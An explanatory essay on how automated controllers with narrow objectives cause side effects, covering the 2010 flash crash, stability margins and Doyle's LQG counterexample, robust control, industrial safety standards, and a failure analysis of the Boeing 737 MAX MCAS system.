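# Limiting the side effects of automated controllers that pursue a narrow objective

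## What a controller is and how a narrow objective causes side effects

An automated controller is a device or program that measures a process and acts on it to reach a target. Thermostats, autopilots and the programs that balance power grids are controllers. The thing a controller acts on, such as a room, an aircraft or a grid, is the controlled process, and the quantity it holds steady, minimises or maximises is its objective. Engineers have good mathematics for reaching an objective, but a more mixed record with the damage a controller can do to things its objective leaves out. Over the decades, they have developed several methods for limiting that damage.

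A household thermostat illustrates feedback, the basic principle of a controller. If its sensor measures 18 °C and the owner wants 20 °C, the error, which is the target minus the measurement, is 2 degrees. The thermostat switches the heating on and keeps measuring as the room warms, and the error shrinks until the heating goes off. It needs no information about the weather or open windows, because their effect on the room's temperature shows up in the next measurement.

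Delay makes this harder than it sounds. Radiators take minutes to warm up and stay hot after the boiler stops, so the room drifts past 20 degrees before it cools. A finer controller sets the heat in proportion to the error:

heat = K × (target − measured temperature)

A larger K warms the room sooner, but it also adds more heat before the sensor registers the effect of the earlier heat. Beyond some value of K, each temperature swing is wider than the one before, and engineers call the loop unstable. They use a model to find that value without testing it on the real process. A model is a simplified mathematical description of how the process responds, such as how fast the room warms and how far the sensor lags. Some controllers also use a built-in model to choose their actions.

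The formula doesn't include the piano beside the radiator. If the dry heat cracks the piano's soundboard, the thermostat has still worked perfectly, and the crack is a side effect, meaning a harmful effect of the controller's actions on something its objective leaves out. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) define the term for AI systems in nearly the same way, as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. In one of their examples, designers carefully test that a self-driving car yields to pedestrians, but the car then soaks pedestrians by driving fast through a puddle. If the car's objective counts only travel time, driving fast through puddles is the best choice.

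The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that when a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. He regarded human supervision as a feedback loop too, but one with a long delay, like a driver who reacts to a wall after hitting it.

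### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund group set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The order, worth about $4.1 billion, was an ordinary hedge against possible losses on shares the group already owned. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated what followed and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

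*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length. The program measured how many contracts had traded in the previous minute and aimed to sell 9% of that number, "without regard to price or time". If 10,000 contracts had traded, it aimed to sell 900. Under such a rule, the program's own sales can raise its next quota. This happens if each contract it sells leads to more than about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, including that sale.

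The program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when traders were already uneasy about economic news from Europe. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds, absorbed some of the selling at first, as did longer-term buyers and traders who bought E-minis while selling the matching shares. But by 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the figure at the start of the day. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

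Exchange software called Stop Logic interrupted the fall. It acts when a chain of automatic orders is about to push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points either way, or roughly half a percent. At 2:45:28 it stopped all trades in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied at once, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

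How much of this the selling program caused is disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied to the regulators the day after their release. It pointed out that the order was 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half of the order went through while prices were rising. The seller, Waddell & Reed, argued in a statement published in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

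These figures are probably right, and some of them fit the regulators' own: 35,000 contracts on the way down leaves 40,000 for the way up. They prove less than they seem to. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will fall below 9% of current volume whenever trading speeds up, so a low share in the worst minutes is partly what the rule itself would produce. And a share of turnover is the wrong yardstick for the strain on a market in which the same contract can pass through many hands. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at how much the go-betweens were willing to hold. Over four days, including 6 May, the combined net holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Someone other than the intermediaries had to take nearly all of the 75,000, and had to do it within about twenty minutes. (All four of these researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees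 or contractors, and the regulators drew partly on an early version of their study, so the study and the official findings are not independent of each other.)

Aldrich and colleagues, working independently of the regulators, examined every order in the E-mini book to the millisecond. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation, a large and clumsy sale in a market under stress. They were much more doubtful about the US government's later accusation that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had helped to cause the crash with sell orders he never meant to fill, because those orders sat far from the current price, and imbalances so deep in the book had almost no relation to later price movements. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer suggestive evidence that the trading that normally keeps linked markets in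 step also broke down, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one place. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, wrote of the official findings that "there was no one culprit". The most defensible reading is that the program was a necessary cause of the crash alongside several other conditions, though nobody can rerun the afternoon without it to check.

The five-second pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough to cause it. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late just as the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and prices began to recover almost immediately afterwards, at nearly the same time as the pause. The researchers call this finding preliminary.

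### An omission, a wrong model or a broken part

A controller can cause harm because its objective omits something, because its model of the process is wrong, or because a part fails. It helps to distinguish these causes because their remedies differ. The selling program is a good example because at least two of them were present.

The objective specified a number of contracts and a rate, but had no term for the price. A human trader with the same order might well have stopped when buyers vanished, but the program had no instruction to slow down when the price fell. It met its objective, finishing the sale in about twenty minutes. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects like this, which don't interfere with the assigned task, are typically the ones that are hard to identify at design time. Leaving out the price hurt the seller as well as bystanders, much as in Wiener's factory.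 Menkveld and Yueshen show that such a crash can be extremely costly to the seller.

The wrong model is harder to see because nobody wrote it down as a model. Selling a fixed share of trading volume is sensible if heavy trading means there are many buyers, as it does on most days. On 6 May, by Chilton's account, volume was very high but sellers were having difficulty finding buyers, so the assumption behind the rule was false. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a milder example from Boston, where self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. Avoiding obstacles was a good objective, but the cars' model lacked the fact that a gull moves if a car edges forward. The engineers later added it.

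CME Group maintained that its systems worked properly all day, and none of the accounts of the crash depends on a fault in the selling program. The late trade reports were the closest thing to a failed sensor, but it is still unsettled whether they caused the crash or were a symptom of it.

A rough test separates the three. If the harm would still occur with every part working and an exact model of the process, the objective is at fault. In practice, the line between an omission from the objective and a wrong model can blur, as it does here, because a program with a price limit would not have needed a model of what volume means.

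### The defences

The oldest defence is a safety margin, the distance between normal operation and the point at which harm or instability begins. In the E-mini market, the waiting buy orders were such a margin. They had shrunk by more than 99% since the morning, but the program kept selling by the same rule. A controller that does not measure its safety margin can use it up.

Failure-mode analysis systematically lists how each part of a system can fail, what effect each failure would have, and how likely it is. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), engineers can start from each component and trace the consequences of its failure upwards, or start from a disaster and trace its possible causes downwards in a fault tree. Listing every component failure is no longer feasible for modern microelectronics, so analysts list failures of whole functions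 instead.

Engineers guard against the failures they find by adding redundancy, which means extra sensors, computers or programs that can take over from a faulty one or outvote it. If two parts each fail once in a thousand hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. But one flood, software error or careless repair can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The FAA warns that the independence assumed in the calculation "may not exist in the practical sense".

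A monitor leaves the main controller alone until that controller is about to do harm. Run-time assurance is the engineering form of this idea. A trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the process leaves its safe set, the states from which harm can still be prevented, and a simpler fallback controller takes over. Stop Logic was similar but cruder. It watched one variable, had one response, and contained no information about the seller or the order. It covered only one market, and CME Group afterwards urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere.

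Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions, but it guarantees nothing beyond that specification. A programmer could have proved that the selling program would never aim above 9% of the last minute's volume, and the proof would have held throughout the crash.

All of these are easier to apply to a controller that stays the same. An adaptive controller changes its own settings by a fixed rule while it operates. A learned controller is produced by training on data or by trial and error, and in some cases the training continues during use. Wiener had seen an early example, a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and practice. He wrote that with such techniques the designer no longer effectively understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and so loses the chance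 to foresee unwanted consequences in time.

### How engineers state what they will tolerate

Before testing a defence, someone has to define what counts as acceptable. The simplest criterion is a forbidden state, such as a lift moving with its doors open. A second is a limit on a variable, such as Stop Logic's limit of 6 index points. Setting a limit requires choosing the variable in advance. For AI agents with open-ended tasks, researchers have instead tried to measure side effects in general.

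The remaining form is a tolerated failure rate. The FAA grades each possible failure condition on large passenger aircraft by severity. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people at most about once in ten million. A catastrophic failure, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

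In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a target of one in ten million for all such causes together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA keeps this figure because the aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe, but does not rely on it alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Testing alone could not confirm such a low rate.

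Factories, railways and chemical plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which sorts requirements into four safety integrity levels (SIL). The software company itemis stresses that a level applies to an individual safety function, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises, not to a whole plant. Analysts choose the level based on how much harm could occur, how long people spend in the danger zone, how likely they are to avert the harm and how likely the event is. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* uses failures per demand to measure functions that act only when needed, and failures per hour for functions that run continuously. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line between the two types at one demand a year.

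| Level | Rarely needed: dangerous failures | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | fewer than 1 in 10 demands | fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | fewer than 1 in 100 demands | fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

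For continuous use, SIL 4, the strictest industrial level, covers failure rates down to one in a billion hours, which is also the aviation figure for catastrophic failures.

Both schemes count failures, and a controller that does exactly what its objective prescribes does not count as a failure. The FAA does ask manufacturers to consider errors in the requirements. For complex systems, it sets no probability for these errors and relies on a disciplined development process, in which engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct and then that the design meets them.

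## Doyle's 1978 regulator: optimal control without a safety margin

By 1975, control theorists could compute the best possible controller for a given model and objective, but their first attempts to use the method on realistic problems were going badly. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a design study for the Trident missile submarine in which a theoretically optimal controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. The study was classified, so their account rests on remarks by Michael Athans, a consultant on the project, in the proceedings of a 1979 workshop.

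In the second, better-documented study, Athans and colleagues at MIT designed controllers for the F-8C, a jet that NASA used to test digital flight control. *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft* (1975) describes how they computed a separate optimal controller for each of 16 flight conditions. The flight program then had to infer the current condition without measuring airspeed or altitude. Safonov and Fan quote the team's later verdict that the work had "pinpointed certain theoretical weaknesses". In *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124*, Athans (1984) wrote that the algorithm "could do several strange things that we could not explain". Many groups had worked on the problem in parallel, but only Honeywell's design, labelled the most conservative, eventually flew.

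Safonov and Fan blame both disappointments on neglect of the stability margin. The F-8C's trouble may instead have come from the way the program combined its 16 controllers, and two doctoral theses failed to settle the question.

### Gain margin and phase margin

A thermostat becomes unstable if its setting K is too large. The strength of the loop is K multiplied by how strongly the process responds, and engineers never know that response exactly. For example, a boiler loses power as it ages, and a rudder has more effect at high speed. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable.

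The phase margin does the same for timing. A sine wave sent around the loop comes back shifted by part of a cycle, which engineers measure in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. The phase margin is the smallest extra lag that makes the loop unstable. If a cycle takes six seconds, a margin of 60 degrees is a delay of one second. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, give 30 degrees as the usual lower limit.

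### The linear-quadratic regulator and its guarantee

The optimal controllers of the 1970s were variants of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). "Linear" means that effects in the model are proportional to causes, and "quadratic" that the objective adds up squares. For the up-and-down motion of the F-8C, the penalty at each instant was, in its simplified form:

(vertical acceleration / 6 g)² + (pitch rate / its maximum)² + (elevator rate / 0.435)²

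The pitch rate is how fast the nose rises or falls, and 0.435 radians per second was the elevator's top speed. The regulator minimises the total penalty over time. Dividing by the maximum values puts the terms on a common scale, so an error of 6 g is bad enough to justify moving the elevator at full speed. The solution is simple to run because the command is a fixed weighted sum of the states, which are the numbers needed to predict the process, such as speeds and angles.

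The LQR needs an exact measurement of every state, which the F-8C did not have. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller instead estimates the states with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the process. The filter compares the copy's predictions with the real measurements and corrects the copy by a fixed fraction of the difference. The regulator then uses the estimates as if they were the true states. If the model is exact and the noise follows a bell curve, no other controller achieves a lower average penalty.

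The LQR comes with a remarkable guarantee, which the teaching text *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives. Suppose an engineer cuts the loop where the command enters the process and sends in a sine wave of frequency ω. The wave that comes back, L(ω), is a point in a plane. Its distance from the origin is the wave's strength and its angle is the shift. Because feedback subtracts what comes back, a wave that returns as exactly −1 times itself keeps going for ever, so −1 is the edge of instability. For an LQR with a single command,

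|1 + L(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency,

which means that L never enters the circle of radius 1 around the point −1.

Both margins follow from this circle. Multiplying the loop's strength by m has the same effect as moving the critical point from −1 to −1/m. The circle covers the line from −2 to 0, so −1/m stays inside it, and the loop stays stable, for every m above one half, however large. A wave of strength 1 that is φ degrees away from −1 lies at a distance of 2 sin(φ/2) from it. This distance must be at least 1, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

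Aircraft designers still rely on this result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based design with another design whose margins were just as large on the study's aircraft model. The LQR margins, however, hold at every flight condition a production design would cover.

The guarantee has exceptions. According to *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023), a regulator with several commands can lose it if the objective penalises the commands jointly rather than one by one. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that no uniform guarantee exists for controllers that act in discrete steps, as digital ones do. In their example, the tolerance for extra gain can be made arbitrarily small.

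### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 it was still an open question whether LQG controllers inherit any of these margins. John Doyle, who was working for Honeywell, answered it in a two-page note with the abstract "There are none." His example is a process with two states, x₁ and x₂. Writing x′ for the rate of change of x, it is:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, w a random disturbance, y the only measurement and v its noise. The strength of the command, m, is assumed to be 1 in the model. Engineers write the same process as 1/(s − 1)², which means that without control it grows about 2.7-fold or more in each unit of time.

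The designer makes two choices. One is q, the weight on deviations in the penalty q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The other is σ, the assumed strength of the disturbance compared with the measurement noise. The optimal regulator is then u = −f·(z₁ + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the filter's estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter is:

z₁′ = z₁ + z₂ + d·(y − z₁)

z₂′ = z₂ + u + d·(y − z₁)

with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The true m does not appear in the filter, which assumes the value 1.

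A few lines of algebra give the limit of stability. At the limit, the loop can come to rest away from its target, so it is enough to set the noise and all four rates of change to zero and look for a solution in which u is not zero.

1. The process is at rest only if x₁ = m·u.
2. Subtracting one filter equation from the other gives z₁ = u, so the measurement differs from the filter's prediction by (m − 1)·u.
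3. The first filter equation then gives z₁ + z₂ = −d·(m − 1)·u.
4. The regulator turns this into u = f·d·(m − 1)·u.

So u can differ from zero only if f·d·(m − 1) = 1, or

m = 1 + 1/(f·d).

Above this value the loop is unstable. The polynomial whose roots are the loop's growth rates has the constant term 1 + (1 − m)·f·d, and when this term is negative, at least one deviation must grow. This happens because the filter multiplies the error in the assumed gain by d and the regulator multiplies the result by f (step 4). The loop becomes unstable once this product is as large as the command itself.

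With q = σ = 1, both f and d are 4.24, and the loop tolerates a process up to 5.6% stronger than the model. With q = σ = 60, both are exactly 10 and the tolerance is 1%, and it shrinks towards zero as q and σ increase further. Doyle remarked that engineers had often used a smaller penalty on control effort and a larger assumed disturbance as informal ways to make a design less sensitive, but in this example these changes make it more sensitive.

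### How often the problem occurs in practice

The chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad later reworked the example and sent Doyle the results in a letter. Skogestad noticed that f and d cannot fall below 4, so no choice of q and σ raises the upper tolerance above 1/16, or 6.25%. He also compared other controllers for the same process in the letter, setting q = 1 for those that use that weight. The last column gives the delay each controller tolerates, in the time units of the process.

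| Controller | Gain can be multiplied by | Phase margin | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 to infinity | 62° | 0.27 |
| Doyle's LQG, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° | 0.13 |
| LQG, disturbance on x₂ only, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° | 0.13 |
| The same, σ = 1 million | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° | 0.25 |
| The same, σ = 1 trillion | 0.47 to 167 | 61° | 0.27 |
| PID | 0.33 to infinity | 46° | 0.08 |

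Skogestad considered it unusual that Doyle's disturbance acts on both states at once. If the filter is designed for a disturbance that enters only where the command does, a very large σ restores the LQR margins. With σ = 1, though, this more ordinary design is almost as fragile as Doyle's. The large σ works because it makes the filter rely far more on the measurements than on the model, whether or not the real disturbance is large. Doyle had suggested fictitious noise of this kind in the original note. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) recounts how the counterexample prompted much research in the 1980s on methods for restoring the lost margins, including loop transfer recovery.

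The PID controller is much simpler. It adds three terms, which are proportional to the error, the error accumulated so far, and the error's rate of change. Skogestad tuned it with his own rule of thumb and was surprised by how well it performed. But it reacts very fast, so it tolerates even less delay than Doyle's fragile design.

These results matter today because of model predictive control (MPC), which Skogestad describes as LQG repackaged and used almost everywhere. At each step, an MPC program computes the best sequence of future commands but carries out only the first. Skogestad objects that most proofs of its stability assume perfect measurement of every state, as the LQR does. *Constrained nonlinear output regulation using model predictive control* (2020) confirms that a version that treats estimates as true states may not be stable if one of the proof's conditions fails. In *Deleted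 MPC details*, Skogestad (2023) adds that testing a controller against a list of possible models can mislead, because the worst delay may lie between those of two listed models.

Skogestad asked Doyle whether the problem had disappeared because fragile designs are rare when engineers choose reasonable weights. That may well explain much of MPC's good record, but reasonable weights can still produce a fragile design. MacMillan and McCuller computed LQG controllers for LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. They used noise measured at the detector and an objective tied to its scientific task, not an example contrived to be fragile. Every one of their controllers for the angle of the mirrors had a phase margin below 10 degrees.

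Skogestad also asked for an example in which the process is stable on its own, since Doyle had written that these are easy to construct. Lee and colleagues have published one, for a controller that acts in discrete steps. They also studied the case where engineers must learn the model from data. In their version of Doyle's process, the designer reduces the sensor noise and the penalty on commands together. The optimal value of the objective barely changes, but after a hundredfold reduction a learning algorithm needs about a thousand times more data to come equally close to it. This holds for every algorithm of the kind they consider, once data are plentiful. A better sensor makes learning harder here because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive, and small errors in the model then do more harm.

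### Writing model error into the specification

LQG fails in this way because its objective contains no term for errors in the model. In robust control, which grew out of these failures, the designer states how large the model error could be and looks for a controller that remains stable for every error up to that size.

The basic tool is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames and Irwin Sandberg developed in the 1960s. A loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their largest amplifications is below 1. To use the theorem, the engineer treats the nominal closed loop as one part and the model error as the other. In Doyle's example with q = σ = 1, the closed loop amplifies slow signals by f·d, or 17.9, and faster ones by less. The theorem therefore allows an error of up to 1/17.9, the same 5.6%. To tolerate an error of 50%, the designer would need a controller that keeps the largest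 amplification below 2.

LQG minimises an average over all frequencies and can leave a tall, narrow peak. H-infinity control, which Zames introduced in 1981, minimises the peak. MacMillan and McCuller combined the two by searching for the lowest noise among controllers whose peak stays below a chosen limit. If the limit is γ, the phase margin is at least about 1/γ radians, so a limit of 1.27 ensures a margin of 45 degrees, which is roughly what they achieved.

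Noise rose with every increase in the phase margin, but most of the performance lost to robustness was available only with a controller too fragile to use. In simulation, the new designs still outperformed LIGO's existing hand-tuned controller. At the same phase margin, their control noise reduced the observatory's detection range by about a tenth as much.

Real processes have several errors at once, such as one in each control surface of an aircraft. Checking them one at a time is unsafe because a loop can tolerate each error alone but fail when two small ones coincide. The plain small-gain test lumps them into a single block, which is too cautious because it includes combinations that cannot occur. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value for this case. Its reciprocal is the size of the smallest set of errors, each in its proper place, that makes the loop unstable.

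All of these guarantees depend on the stated size of the error. By 1980, studies at MIT had also found extremely small margins in the standard adaptive controllers of the time.

### Bode's integral

Some of the price is unavoidable, whatever the design method. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Below 1 the controller suppresses the disturbance, and above 1 it amplifies it. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, showed in the 1940s that for a stable loop around a process that is stable on its own,

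∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas must cancel. If a controller halves disturbances over a band 10 hertz wide, it must double them over another 10 hertz, or quadruple them if only 5 hertz are available. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. In practice, the band available for amplification is limited because actuators and sensors cannot respond at very high frequencies. In the LIGO study, the LQG controllers without a limit concentrated the amplification in a peak near 10 hertz, where signals came through about 70 times stronger than steady ones.

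For an unstable process, the right-hand side is π times the sum of its growth rates (plus those of the controller, if it is unstable too). Doyle's process has two growth rates of 1, so the total is 2π, and the controller must amplify disturbances at some frequencies even if it suppresses none at others. If all of that amplification falls within a band of 10 radians per unit of time, disturbances there grow by a factor of about 1.9 on average.

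Bode's formula applies to loops whose response falls at least with the square of the frequency. The response of an LQR with perfect, instant measurements falls only in proportion to the frequency. The LQR can therefore guarantee that |1 + L| ≥ 1, which keeps the magnitude of S = 1/(1 + L) from exceeding 1, without contradicting the formula. Any real sensor or motor adds some lag, so a real loop must amplify at some frequencies, and the infinite gain margin holds only for the idealised loop.

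### Variables outside the model

A good stability margin means that the modelled variables will return to their targets even if the model is somewhat wrong, but they can still go too far on the way. A submarine with stable depth control could break the surface before it settles, so better margins alone might not have kept the simulated Trident under water. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) treats limits on the states and stability margins as separate requirements. The usual LQR margins don't carry over to the optimal controller among those that respect the limits, so the paper uses a different design to certify both.

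A margin also doesn't protect anything the model leaves out. A thermostat with a phase margin of 60 degrees dries out the piano as much as one with a margin of 10. LIGO's engineers faced a similar side effect, because the commands that steady a mirror's angle also leak into the distance measurement and can hide a gravitational wave. MacMillan and McCuller could limit this effect because earlier work had measured the leak, so they could add the lost detection range to the objective with its own weight.

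## The Boeing 737 MAX: failure analysis of a controller that trusted one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two planes died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019). On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Apart from that sensor, MCAS worked as designed. Its objective concerned how heavy the control column feels to the pilot and did not include whether the pilot could still hold the nose up.

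### What MCAS measured and moved

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. In a few situations outside normal flight, such as the approach to a stall, the engines' size and position make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow (FAA, 2020). A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. A pilot who pulls towards one is supposed to feel growing resistance, which MCAS restored.

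MCAS measured the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, with a small vane on the side of the nose. The MAX has one vane on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with retracted flaps, the wing surfaces that pilots extend for take-off and landing.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A motor tilts the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, which means keeping it level without constant effort from the pilot. The elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser, follows the control column. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and less at high speed. The pilot then had to pull harder on the column. Once the angle of attack fell, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

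Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the measured angle of attack was still high, it began a new nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If a pilot undid 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, after five rounds the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place, the same as after one uncorrected command.

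### The two accident flights

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reconstructs the Lion Air flight from the flight data recorder:

1. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one for the whole flight. During take-off it set off the captain's stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the column. The aircraft also uses the angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude readings, so the left and right instruments disagreed about those too.
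2. The crew retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to operate. It trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds.
3. The crew trimmed the nose back up. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS trimmed it down again.
4. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them.
5. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time, but only partly at the end, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

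Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. A different crew had the same false reading on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain noticed the automatic trimming and used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

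The FAA concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of the problem could diagnose it and use the existing procedure. This was a bold inference from two flights with the same fault, one of which had crashed. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised version of the procedure.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds, the captain partly corrected it, and MCAS trimmed down again. The crew then discussed the cut-out switches, and the recorder data are consistent with their using them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The first officer tried the hand-operated trim wheel and said it was not working. Boeing's data showed that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds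 of force, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the findings of an independent panel that reviewed the repair. Two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time.

### Three ways to look for failures in advance

Aircraft makers begin with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working, worked incorrectly or activated when it shouldn't, and they rate the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines the failure rate the FAA permits and how much protection the design needs.

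A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the form of failure analysis that works upwards from the parts. In many industries, the team also scores each failure it lists from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means that people are least likely to catch the problem before it does harm. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first. Aircraft certification relies on severity classes and probabilities instead, but the scores are a convenient way to see how the method works. Here is a short FMEA of the original MCAS, with scores invented for illustration:

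| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensor reads too high | Repeated nose-down commands, along with false stall and airspeed warnings | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |
| Angle-of-attack sensor reads too low | MCAS stays off near a stall and the column feels too light | 5 | 4 | 8 | 160 |
| Flight computer chip sends false trim commands | The stabiliser keeps moving nose-down | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |

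Even these three rows show the dependence on one sensor. They also show a weakness in the scoring, because the chip fault can destroy the aircraft yet ranks below a control column that feels too light. Each score is only a rank (a severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a 5), so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. A sensible team treats every severity of 10 as urgent, whatever the product.

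The occurrence score should come from service records. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Turning this count into a rate also requires the number of flight hours. For the detection score, the committee quotes a 2014 Boeing email about MCAS failing to operate. The engineers considered this failure minor if a warning light alerted the crew, and major if nothing did.

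A fault tree works downwards from a disaster. For MCAS, the top of the tree is a dive into the ground, which requires two things: an unwanted nose-down command and a crew that does not stop it in time. The command can come from a false sensor reading or from a computer fault. For rare, independent events, engineers add the probabilities of alternative causes and multiply those of causes that must coincide:

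P(crash) ≈ (P(false reading) + P(computer fault)) × P(crew does not stop it)

Suppose a false high reading occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and computer faults are negligible. If one crew in 100 fails to stop MCAS, a crash occurs about once in 10 million flight hours. To meet the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion flight hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. In reality, three crews faced the fault and two lost the aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate the crew failure rate, but they make a rate as low as one in 10,000 very hard to believe.

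Multiplying the probabilities of the two conditions at the top of the tree was also wrong in principle, because the conditions shared a cause. The false reading that started MCAS also set off the alarms that made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening. The chance that both conditions would occur was therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

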